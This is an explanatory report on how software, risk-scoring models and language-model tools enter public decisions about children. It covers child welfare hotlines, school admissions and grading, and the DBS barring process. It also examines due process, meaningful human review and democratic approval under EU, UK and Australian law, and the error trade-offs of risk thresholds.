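# Automated decisions about children: due process, human review and democratic approval

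## Where software enters decisions about children

Public bodies in many countries use software when they make decisions about children. Child welfare agencies use it to help choose which families to investigate for abuse or neglect. Education authorities use it to allot school places and sometimes to set grades, and benefit offices use it to work out what a family receives. A decision is automated if the software makes it, or shapes it so strongly that the official adds little. When an official weighs a score or summary and then decides, this is usually called decision support. Both have led to disputes about what procedure the state owes the child and family, what a human reviewer must be able to do, and whether a legislature or the public has to approve a system before an agency uses it.

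### One report of neglect, from the phone call to the foster home

In an invented case, a teacher in an American county phones the child abuse hotline about Maya, a seven-year-old who has come to school hungry and in the same clothes four days in a row. Her mother works nights, and the teacher thinks nobody else is at home.

The hotline worker must decide whether the report leads to an investigation, which agencies call screening. According to the Child Welfare Information Gateway, a US federal information service, the worker screens a report in when there is enough information to suggest an investigation. The worker may screen it out when there is too little information to follow up, or when the facts fall outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. The agency makes this decision alone, without a judge, and Maya's mother does not know that anyone has called.

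Software can enter the decision as soon as the worker types in the family's names. A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses records the government already holds to score how likely a later event is, such as a child's placement in foster care. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used one at its hotline since 2016. Suppose the model gives Maya 9 out of 10, mostly because of two old reports about her mother's former partner. The worker might not have opened an investigation based on the teacher's account alone, but does so after seeing the score.

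American child welfare agencies received 4.365 million referrals in federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post on the federal data. The remaining roughly 2.3 million went no further than the hotline. From the referrals screened in, investigators identified 532,228 children as victims.

A caseworker now visits Maya's home. In California the visit happens immediately or within ten days, depending on the danger, according to *Child Welfare Services* (2019), an outline from the state's health and human services agency (CalHHS). The caseworker talks to Maya and her mother, looks in the fridge, and judges whether the girl can safely stay. Some software at this stage is for the supervisor. Los Angeles County began a pilot in 2021 that gives supervisors earlier access to a family's case history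 and risk indicators, according to Safe and Stable Futures, an advocacy group that favours such models. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reported in December 2025 that Idaho planned a similar supervision module, plus a tool that finds family relationships faster than a manual search. The caseworker may also have an AI transcription tool that turns a recording of the visit into case notes.

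If the caseworker concludes that Maya is not safe, a judge becomes involved. A Californian social worker needs a warrant to remove a child unless there are exigent circumstances, meaning an emergency that leaves no time to get one. Some other states allow removal without a court order. In California, the worker then files a petition, and a detention hearing follows within 48 hours. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *How the Child Welfare System Works*, the court can make temporary orders, then take evidence at a later adjudicatory hearing and decide whether maltreatment occurred.

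Software can influence that hearing even if nobody shows the judge a risk score, because the evidence includes caseworkers' notes. British social workers have caught AI transcription tools producing "gibberish" around names and false reports of suicidal ideation, according to Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?*. If a false report like that about Maya's mother remained in the file, the judge would read it as something the caseworker had heard her say.

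A judge who orders out-of-home care also orders visits and the services that the parents must complete (Center for Justice Innovation, 2022). The agency usually chooses the foster home. On September 30, 2026, Indiana began work on an algorithm to match children with families by looking for patterns in past successful placements. It is one of ten jurisdictions with a federal grant for such pilots. Staff will review the matches and can override them, according to *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (Focal News, 2026). In 2025, 228 Indiana children stayed in an agency office for more than 23 hours. When a child is staying in an office, the case manager has little reason to turn down the first match.

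Prediction can continue after a child is placed. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026), a bibliography from the National Children's Advocacy Center, summarises a study by Chor and colleagues, who used records of 12,621 young people in one Midwestern state to predict who would need help to keep a placement from breaking down. The programme had limited room, so they tested how well each model picked out the 100 young people with the highest need. For the best models, precision (the share of flagged people who had the need) was ten times the baseline.

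Other possible uses are further from the individual child. The federal Administration for Children and Families promotes predictive models, and its *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) lists current and possible uses that include monitoring families whose children remain at home, selecting cases for quality review, staffing by risk, and recruiting foster carers.

In Maya's case, the score comes earlier than the judge, the lawyers and the evidence. This is typical of the best-known American tools, which agencies use at the hotline or during the investigation, when officials have the most discretion and families have the least formal protection.

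### The same question in schools

Software enters decisions about schooling at several comparable points, although no single file passes from one official to the next. The legal arrangements vary by country, and the table shows the common pattern.

| Decision | What software can do | Who usually holds the legal power |
|---|---|---|
| School places | Rank applicants by criteria such as distance or siblings, then match them to the schools their parents listed | The district, local authority or school that sets the criteria |
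| Grades | Mark answers, or estimate a result from earlier results | The school or examination body |
| Dropout warnings | Score pupils on attendance, marks and discipline records | Often nobody makes a formal decision; a teacher or counsellor chooses whether to act |
| Discipline | Flag messages or behaviour, or count infractions towards a threshold | The principal or head teacher, often with an appeal to a board or panel for serious sanctions |
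| Special education | Screen for likely needs, or draft a support plan | In the United States, a team that includes the parents; in England, the local authority, with an appeal to a tribunal |

A program that matches children to school places comes close to making a purely automated decision, since it applies the criteria to thousands of children and nobody reconsiders each case. But a pupil who is refused a place at least gets a letter and, in many systems, can appeal. A dropout warning can be harder to challenge, because teachers who have read that a pupil is "high risk" may treat that pupil differently for years without any decision the pupil could appeal.

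### Rules, predictions and summaries

Some of this software only applies fixed rules. A programmer translates a provision such as "pay the supplement if household income is below the limit and the child is under five" into code. The same facts always give the same result, and a lawyer can check the code against the provision line by line. Errors come from bad data or from a programmer who has misread the law.

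Paper checklists came before predictive models. In a June 2026 talk, Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, a critic of these systems, said that many agencies have for years used Structured Decision Making tools, which are questionnaires scored using statistics from past cases. Predictive models search large collections of administrative data and assign a probability to a future outcome (Glaberson, 2026). The data often come from benefits offices, schools, hospitals and criminal courts as well as child welfare records. ACF says that most American agencies still depend on manual tools with pre-set questions and weights, and argues that those tools predict poorly.

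To build such a model, developers need an outcome that appears in past records. Those records do not show directly whether a child was in danger, so developers use a stand-in, such as a new report or a removal from home. Glaberson objects that the resulting model may predict what the child welfare system will do to a family, when the hotline worker needs to know whether the child is at risk today. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a further, technical difficulty. The worker needs to know the chance of a new referral if the agency does not investigate, but nobody can observe that chance for families the agency did investigate, because the investigation and any services may have changed what happened next.

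Agencies use language models, the word-predicting technology behind chatbots, to transcribe visits, summarise files and draft documents. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families involved for too long. They used a language model to find passages in caseworkers' notes that related to the goals in each family's service plan. The model could help identify progress or deviation from the plan, but it failed on cases that depended on a social worker's trained judgment, which were the cases where practitioners would have wanted help.

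A summary is in one way harder for a family to challenge than a score. A parent who learns of a score of 9 can ask why it is not a 4, but a summary that leaves out the grandmother who collects Maya on Thursdays contains nothing that looks like an error. Language models are also being tested as risk predictors. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* tested them on synthetic hotline records. In another study in the National Children's Advocacy Center bibliography, Wilkins and Benett asked ChatGPT and 581 social workers predictive questions about 12 anonymised referrals. ChatGPT beat the average social worker on 11 of the 12, though the difference was not statistically significant.

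### How common the systems are

Predictive models remain rare in the United States, and the federal government is pushing for more. Representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended a federal meeting about them in December 2025, and by StateScoop's count only four states among them had counties that used the models. Idaho has since deployed one statewide, according to Safe and Stable Futures. The Markup reported in May 2025 that New York City also uses an algorithm to assess families for risk. That article appears in *Data and Automation in Child Welfare*, a reading list from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. The national survey of such tools on the list dates from 2021, so anyone who wants a current count has to piece it together from news reports and advocates' leaflets.

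In England, by contrast, more councils report using AI in children's services than rule-based automation. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, surveyed the heads of data or digital in children's services in November 2025, and 110 of 151 authorities replied. *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) reports that 79 percent of them use AI in children's services. Of those, 95 percent use Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, and 53 percent use Magic Notes, a product designed for social care. Only 16 percent of all respondents use rule-based automation in their case management systems. Four percent have an AI strategy specific to children's services, although 74 percent have guidance for staff.

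The 79 percent therefore mostly reflects the use of assistants and note-taking tools, and is not the share of councils that score families. The nearest figure for prediction is in the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), where 20 percent of councils reported using predictive AI across all their functions. When the Department for Education opened a call for evidence in March 2026, it acknowledged in *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026) that it, too, had "limited information" on how councils use these tools in practice.

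### The legal words

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. In Maya's state, a statute defines neglect and gives the agency the power to investigate it. This power is called statutory authority, and the agency may not act without it. Statutes leave gaps, which the agency fills with its own rules, such as how fast a caseworker must visit. The agency adopts binding rules through rulemaking, a procedure that usually includes public notice and a comment period.

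Within the limits of the statute and the rules, officials have discretion, meaning legal freedom to choose between outcomes in an individual case. The hotline worker had discretion over how to handle the teacher's call. If the county instructs its staff to investigate every child who scores 8 or more, they lose most of that discretion, and the instruction works much like a rule even if the county never went through rulemaking.

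Due process is the procedure the state must follow before or after it takes away something the law protects, such as a parent's custody of a child. British and Commonwealth lawyers call it procedural fairness. It usually includes notice of the case against you, a chance to answer, and a decision-maker with no stake in the result.

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. Maya's mother would be seeking judicial review if she asked a court to rule that the county had no power to feed hospital records into its model. The judge who hears evidence about Maya's empty fridge is not conducting judicial review, because that judge is deciding the facts directly.

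A seven-year-old cannot bring that claim alone. Parents normally act for their children, but in a neglect case the parents are defending themselves, and their wishes may differ from the child's needs. The judge may therefore appoint a lawyer for the child or a Court Appointed Special Advocate, usually a trained volunteer who reports on the child's interests. Parents can hire a lawyer or may have one appointed by the court, according to Faces & Voices of Recovery's *Handout 2.3.2 Common Roles Involved in a Child Welfare Case* (2026). States differ on whether parents have a right to a lawyer at every hearing. Nobody represents Maya or her mother at the hotline, where the score appears.

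### Fair procedure, human control and public authority

People who object to these systems often combine three separate complaints. The first is about fair procedure for a single person, such as whether a family knew about the decision and could respond to it. The second is about human control of a single decision. The law distinguishes human review, in which a person who can change the result examines the output, from meaningful human review, in which that person also has the understanding, information, time and authority to reach a different result. The third is about the system as a whole, and who gave the agency permission to use it. Democratic approval means permission given by an elected body, or through a public procedure that an elected body has set.

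An automated system can meet two of the three requirements of due process, human review and democratic approval, and fail the third. For example, a parliament might, after a long debate, pass an act under which a computer stops a family's child benefit when the child's school attendance falls below 90 percent. Parents receive a notice and may appeal to a tribunal if the attendance figure is wrong. If a girl spends five weeks in hospital and her attendance falls below the threshold, her family loses the benefit. Her parents have no grounds for appeal because the figure is correct, and no official has the power to make an exception for her.

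Suppose a county director uses unspent technology funds to buy a model that scores hotline reports. Two experienced screeners read every report before they look at the score, and they overrule it often and without penalty. Families get a letter with the score and a number to call. The county council has never heard of the model, and the state's statute, written decades earlier, authorizes the agency to "receive and assess reports". However careful the screeners are, their work cannot settle whether those words cover a score built from hospital and court records.

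Suppose a state legislature authorises a model by name, requires a supervisor to review every high score, and makes the scores secret. The software merges one father's record with that of a cousin who has the same name, and the agency investigates the father three times. He cannot discover the error, and the supervisor, who sees only the merged record, has no reason to suspect it.

The remedies differ as well. The father needs to see the record and correct it, and the girl in hospital needs an official who is allowed to depart from the formula. The county's problem affects every family the county has scored, including those it treated well, and only a court ruling on the old statute or a decision by elected representatives can resolve it.

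Official reassurances tend to address only human control. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* quotes Alex Adams, who heads the Administration for Children and Families, as saying that the new federal pilots "focus on decision support, not decision making". His statement doesn't address whether Maya's mother may see the 9 or who allowed the county to compute it. What he says about human control is true only if the hotline worker would sometimes have disregarded the 9.

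## When a computer's output counts as a decision

Most legal protections for people dealing with a public body begin when it makes a decision. A person who receives a decision can usually ask for reasons, appeal or go to court, and under European data protection law may be able to demand an explanation of how a computer reached it. Few of these rights apply to advice that an official receives from inside the agency. If an agency can describe its software as advice, as Alex Adams described the new federal pilots, it may not have to explain the software to a family.

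The family can still challenge what the official did next, but this may not help them much. If Maya's mother objected to the investigation, the hotline worker could explain why a score of 9 seemed worrying without knowing why the score was 9.

Courts and legislatures have distinguished decisions from advice in several ways, and the same software's output can count as a decision in one country and as advice in another.

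### Scores that others rely on

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The word "solely" seems to exclude any system in which a person takes the final step. On that reading, an agency could avoid the article by having an employee approve each output without reviewing it.

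The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with part of this problem in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

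The court held that Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. The second condition was met because software alone produced the score. The third was met because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played a "determining role", calculating it counted as the decision, regardless of who later signed the refusal letter.

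The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker. The bank could not give her one either, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

That argument fits a child protection hotline less well. The court expressly tied it to a situation with three parties, whereas a county that builds its own model and employs its own screeners both holds the information and makes the decision. A later court could therefore limit *SCHUFA* to scores that pass between organisations. The broader reading seems better to me on the court's own reasoning, since its interpretation of "decision" does not depend on the number of parties. An agency that controls both the model and the label also has at least as much opportunity to evade the rule.

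It is harder to establish how strongly a screener draws on a score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the CJEU took this fact from the German court's description. In a dispute about a hotline, somebody would have to prove it, and the share of high-scoring families that screeners investigate could mislead. Suppose screeners investigate 95 of every 100 families who score 9. They may be following the score, or they may be responding to a history of injuries that also raised the score. To find out, a court would need to know what screeners did with similar reports when they could not see a score, and usually only the agency has those records.

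The same decision can affect parents and children differently. An investigation does not in itself change anyone's legal rights, but most parents would consider a caseworker's search of their kitchen significant. For a child in danger, a low score may matter more than a high one, because no caseworker visits.

### The sentence about children

EU laws open with numbered paragraphs, called recitals, in which the legislators explain their aims. Recital 71 of the GDPR describes automated decisions and the safeguards they should have. It adds that such a measure "should not concern a child", but Article 22 contains no equivalent sentence.

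A recital is not binding on its own. In *Nilsson*, a 1998 case about cattle breeding, the EU court held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. Judges do use recitals to choose between possible readings of an article, as the court did in *SCHUFA*. It relied on recital 71 to read "decision" broadly. It also held that national laws authorising automated decisions "must" include safeguards for which the recital uses only "should". Because OQ, the borrower in that case, was an adult, the court had no reason to apply the recital's sentence about children.

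In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities did not treat the sentence as an absolute ban, because the article contains no matching ban. They advised organisations generally not to rely on the exceptions when a decision concerns a child, but accepted that an automated decision might sometimes be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. A child protection agency could easily argue that its decisions fit this example, but a school that let software set its grades would find that harder.

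In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Public bodies rarely deal with children under a contract, so this second change would matter more to lenders than to schools or welfare offices. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so people could still dispute when a computer's advice amounts to a decision.

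### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

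This deals with the clerk and the button more directly than *SCHUFA* does. Another part of the same section sets a different test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not be entirely automated if a clerk could press a different button, even if the clerk never did.

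Parliament loosened the rules for decisions that do count as automated. Article 22 prohibited them, with exceptions. The four new articles, which don't mention children, generally let a public body take significant decisions by computer if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule applies if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The body then needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law that requires or authorises the decision. This rule would often apply to decisions based on child welfare files, which are full of health information, but rarely to a program that allots school places by distance.

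Article 22D also allows the Secretary of State to make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. For example, the regulations could specify whether a quick look at a risk score is enough.

For now, organisations have to rely mainly on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* adopts the statutory definition, and the law firm Burges Salmon notes that a consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026. Wiggin, another law firm, says the draft gives "decision" an "expansive meaning". A&O Shearman reports that the ICO's guidance on children's information acknowledges that profiling and automated decisions about children are possible.

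The ICO has also examined whether organisations describe their tools accurately, though in recruitment rather than children's services. Many employers told it that their tools only supported decisions, but Inside Privacy reports that the ICO's evidence suggested the tools were making significant decisions about candidates, often with no meaningful human involvement. The employers may have believed what they said. A manager who interviews the 40 applicants that software has picked out of 1,000 does choose whom to hire, but has made no decision about the other 960.

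### A human mental process in Australia

The Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer-generated letter was a decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and had asked it to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it was sent. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 as a payout figure "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow money and paid on time. The tax office later decided to cancel only part of the interest.

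In this case the citizen wanted the computer's output to count as a decision. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not decide again. He lost by two judges to one. The majority agreed that his reading of the letter was the natural one. But they held that a decision needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of that conclusion, and that the officer had not reached any conclusion about the interest.

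Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have considered whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. The idea that decisions involve human thought, he wrote, "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The majority thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often, but Kerr doubted that because agencies now rely so much on automated systems. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

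Taken literally, the majority's test would mean that a fully automated system never makes a decision. If a computer stopped a family's benefit, the family might argue that nobody had lawfully stopped it, or might find that there was no decision to appeal against. An agency could also go back on a letter telling a mother that she owed nothing. But the majority accepted that their general statement might not apply to every issue, and the judgment concerns one power in one tax statute.

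Australian drafters now deal with the difficulty through a legal fiction. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for agencies that want new legislation, explains that an act should treat the computer's decision as that of a named office-holder, such as the minister or the head of the department. Because the act supplies a decision-maker, the mental process no longer matters. A system that itself makes decisions under legislation needs express authority from Parliament.

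The guidance defines automated decision-making far more widely than the European laws do. It includes recommendations, summaries and data matching, even if an official decides afterwards. It also lists choices that call for judgment and need particular care before anyone automates them. The first example is whether to start an investigation, which is the hotline worker's choice about Maya. The guidance is not a statement of official policy, and general legislation is still some way off. In September 2026 Kate Chaney (2026), a member of the Australian parliament, put forward a bill on automated decisions that would affect disability and unemployment payments. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own framework.

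### The uses listed in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, so nobody has to establish first whether a system's output is a decision. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, several of which affect children directly. Developers and users of these systems have duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

| Use listed in Annex III | Example involving a child |
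|---|---|
| Deciding admission to schools and other institutions, or assigning people to them | A model ranks applicants to a secondary school |
| Evaluating what someone has learned | Software marks an exam essay |
| Assessing what level of education someone should receive | A model recommends an academic or a vocational track |
| Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | A webcam system flags a pupil who looks away |
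| Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming them | A welfare office predicts which child benefit claims are wrong |

The list covers only AI systems, a term that, according to the act's recitals, excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that matches pupils to schools by distance and siblings may therefore fall outside the act.

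An exemption can still allow a version of the "only advice" argument. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system that does preparatory tasks can qualify, but one that profiles people never does. A welfare office could not use the exemption for a model that scores individual claimants, but it might be able to use it for a tool that only puts their documents in order.

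Child protection scoring does not clearly fall within Annex III. The nearest entry, on essential benefits and services, would probably cover a model that decides which families qualify for home help. It fits investigations less well, since families don't apply or qualify for them. Another entry covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only if they are used by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities. That entry would cover a police force that scored children's risk of abuse, but might not cover a welfare office using the same model. The European Commission has the power to add to the list, which would be a cleaner solution than reading "services" broadly enough to include investigations.

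The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators have moved the date to 2 December 2027. The duties will not apply until then, even to a school admissions model that is plainly on the list.

### New York City: choosing which families to review

According to the news site Defector, New York City's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), says its models only prioritize cases for staff and make no final decisions. ACS argues that public oversight is therefore unnecessary. The Social Science Research Council describes two models. One dates from 2017 and assesses families receiving preventive services. The other, launched in 2018, is used to find the cases with the highest risk of severe harm to a child.

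Most of what the public knows about the second model comes from The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), an investigation based partly on an internal audit that reporters obtained through a records request. ACS built the model from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended with a child severely harmed. It uses 279 variables, including earlier injuries, earlier contact with ACS, the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, and the caretaker's physical and mental health. The length in minutes of calls to the agency about a child also counts towards the score.

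ACS opens tens of thousands of investigations a year but can give extra review to only 200 or 300 cases a month, which the model selects. A senior specialist may then call a meeting with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's family court lawyers.

The auditors found that the model identified past cases of harm better than the criteria ACS had previously used, such as whether the child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. They also concluded that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", and that variables such as geography might be partial proxies for race. Severe harm is so rare that the model's predictions about the hundreds of flagged cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct".

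Staff decide what happens to a flagged family, as ACS says, but its model appears to determine which families get extra review, much as the recruitment software did with job applicants. The Markup describes no stage at which anyone reconsiders a family just below the cut-off. If the British test applied in New York, it would be hard to find meaningful human involvement in that selection. ACS would then have to argue that being selected has no significant effect. It has no study to support this, because it has never examined whether the extra review changes the outcome of a case. Its spokesperson told The Markup that such an experiment was not feasible.

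ACS's better argument is that the model serves the same purpose as its old criteria and is more accurate. If a supervisor had pulled the files of every baby under one for a second look, few people would have called that a decision about each baby. But a parent could have understood the old rule and worked out whether it applied, which nobody can do with 279 weighted variables.

In practice, a New York parent would struggle to raise any of this. State courts generally review only an agency's final determinations, and an internal flag is not close to final. ACS also does not tell families, their lawyers or even its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. One advantage is that caseworkers cannot defer to a score they have never seen. But when a specialist orders another round of interviews, the caseworker who conducts them cannot tell the family why.

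### The Disclosure and Barring Service: summarising the evidence

In the second hard case, the computer produces a summary rather than a score. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers send it referrals about staff who may have caused harm, and under DBS guidance, caseworkers decide who goes on the lists. Since 2026, caseworkers have received an AI summary with referrals made through the online portal. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the transparency record that DBS published in October.

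The tool extracts key points from the evidence and gives a citation for each. It attaches the result when a caseworker first opens the file at triage, where staff decide whether a case goes further. According to the record, the tool "will not be making any automated decisions" and caseworkers still review the evidence. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month. DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, then on roughly 140 real cases.

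Under most of the tests in this section, DBS is right that its summaries are not decisions. A summary contains no recommendation, so it is hard to argue that it plays the "determining role" that a credit score does. Article 22A's reference to profiling does little to change this, because a tool that extracts passages from a file does not obviously evaluate or predict anything about the person. If summaries counted as decisions, a junior colleague's briefing note would raise much the same difficulty, except that it is not automated.

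DBS itself lists over-reliance among the risks. Its remedies include training, management oversight and a requirement that caseworkers read the source material. Whether they can do so depends on their workload. At 75 cases a month each, they handle three or four a day, and four 60-page files would mean reading 240 pages, in addition to the time needed to think about each case. Their involvement is plainly meaningful if they read the pages, but if they come to read only the summary, the software has selected the facts they decide on, and the label would be much harder to defend.

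Broader definitions cover the tool but impose lighter duties. Under the Australian guidance, it would count as automated decision-making but would not require express legislation. British government bodies must publish a transparency record for any tool with "significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect, according to an ICO ruling on the Department for Work and Pensions. That requirement is the reason anyone outside DBS can examine the tool, but it gives the person in the file no right to contest the summary.

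Illingworth worries most about omissions. DBS uses automated checks to confirm that the summary follows from the passages the tool retrieved, but a summary can pass them and still leave out an important page. If the omission counts against a teaching assistant, it may be caught later, because DBS must send anyone it is minded to bar the information it relies on and allow eight weeks for a reply. If the missing page described an assault, the case may stop at triage. The assistant would then have no reason to complain, and Articles 22A to 22D protect only the person whose data the computer processed, so they don't cover the children at the assistant's next school, who are not in the file.

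## How often the tools are wrong, and about whom

A tool that picks out families for investigation can produce a false positive, by flagging a child or family for whom the predicted event would not have happened, or miss a case, by passing over a child who then comes to harm. The number of each error depends partly on how good the model is and partly on how rare the harm is, and rarity makes more difference than most people expect.

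### Ten thousand reports

In a hypothetical county, a hotline receives 10,000 reports a year, each about one child. Serious harm follows 5 percent of them, or 500. The county's model catches 70 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest, so it flags 350 children who are in danger and 1,900 who are not. Only about 16 percent of the 2,250 flagged children are in danger, and the model misses another 150 who are.

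The result looks worse than the model's ratings because 20 percent of 9,500 (1,900) is much more than 70 percent of 500 (350). Statisticians call the share of reports followed by harm, here 5 percent, the base rate. If harm followed only 1 report in 100, the same model would flag 2,050 children, and 70 of those flags, or 3 percent, would be correct.

The flags are still informative, since a flagged child in this county is about eight times as likely to come to harm as an unflagged one. But the share of all reports the model gets right is a nearly useless measure of its performance, even though it is the most natural one. The model gets about 80 percent of reports right, while a program that never flagged anyone would get about 95 percent right.

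The county can choose how high a score must be before the model flags a child. With a higher threshold, the model wrongly flags fewer families but misses more children it should have flagged. The figures below are invented too, but real models show the same pattern.

| Threshold | Children flagged | True cases | False positives | Cases missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
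| Strict | 1,010 | 250 | 760 | 250 | 25% |
| Original | 2,250 | 350 | 1,900 | 150 | 16% |
| Loose | 4,725 | 450 | 4,275 | 50 | 10% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the original one finds 100 more children in danger and wrongly flags 1,140 more families, or about 11 for each child. Loosening it further to find another 100 children wrongly flags 2,375 more families, or about 24 for each child. The county cannot determine from statistics how many wrongly flagged families to accept for each child found, and whoever sets the threshold makes that choice for it.

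Whether the county should use the model depends on how well its screeners would do without it. Suppose that, working without a score, they would also have investigated 2,250 reports and found 225 of the true cases. They would have been wrong 90 percent of the time. The model, wrong 84 percent of the time, would reach 125 more children with the same number of investigations. If the screeners would have found 400 true cases, the county should rely on them instead, even though the model's error rate would still be 84 percent.

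### Harm, removal and re-referral

No real county could fill in that table, because developers train their models to predict a proxy for harm, such as a child's removal from home, and measure errors against that proxy.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used on a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline since 2016, shows how the choice of outcome to predict affects what a score means. Its first version used one model to estimate the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another to estimate the chance that a child whose report the county had dismissed would be reported again within two years. The hotline worker saw the highest score that either model gave any child on the report. In an example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' account of the method, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the older of two children scores 12 for removal and 15 for another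 report, and the younger scores lower on both. The worker sees only the 15, which is a score for the chance of another report and not for the chance of removal.

The county later dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. A family may be reported repeatedly because a parent is violent, but also because a neighbour bears a grudge or a school is conscientious.

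The current version predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years of the report. This is a better stand-in for harm, since a judge has at least heard evidence, but some children suffer badly and never enter foster care, and others enter it who could have stayed at home. Removal also depends on the agency's own habits. If caseworkers have been quick to remove children from parents with psychiatric records, the model will rate such parents as high risk, and it will appear accurate as long as caseworkers continue the practice.

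One way to check a stand-in is to compare it with something the agency does not control. The tool's developers did this in a 2020 paper in *JAMA Pediatrics*, which reported that children with high scores also had more hospital visits for injuries. This is evidence that the score tracks more than the agency's behaviour. The evidence is weaker for neglect, which makes up much of what the tool scores and often leaves no injury.

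Agencies tend to drop this distinction when they describe their models. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The score actually forecasts what the county and its courts will do, so a worker who believed this description would misread a high score as a warning about the parents.

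### What the Allegheny tool does with a report

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse, so the tool does not score those. It scores the other reports, where the county may choose whether to investigate. These make up about four-fifths of the total and include neglect, truancy and parents' drug use.

The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 pieces of information about each, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reported that the data included birth, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), mental health, substance abuse, jail and probation records. Such records contain far less about a family with private insurance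 and a private therapist, and the head of the county's screeners told the news agency that the people his office deals with would therefore score higher than the white middle class. The county has since removed data on welfare payments and food stamps, and has considered adding private insurance records.

Scores run from 1 to 20. If a report scores 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the worker sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to "investigate". If a report scores 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it gets a "low-risk protocol" and the software defaults to no investigation. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county says they regularly do.

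### Compared with staff and checklists

Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners had no scoring tool. They could look up a family's records but rarely had time to read them all. According to the county's review, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here appears to mean the score the model would have given, so a screener who dismissed a high-scoring report because the caller had plainly got the wrong child would count as having made a mistake.

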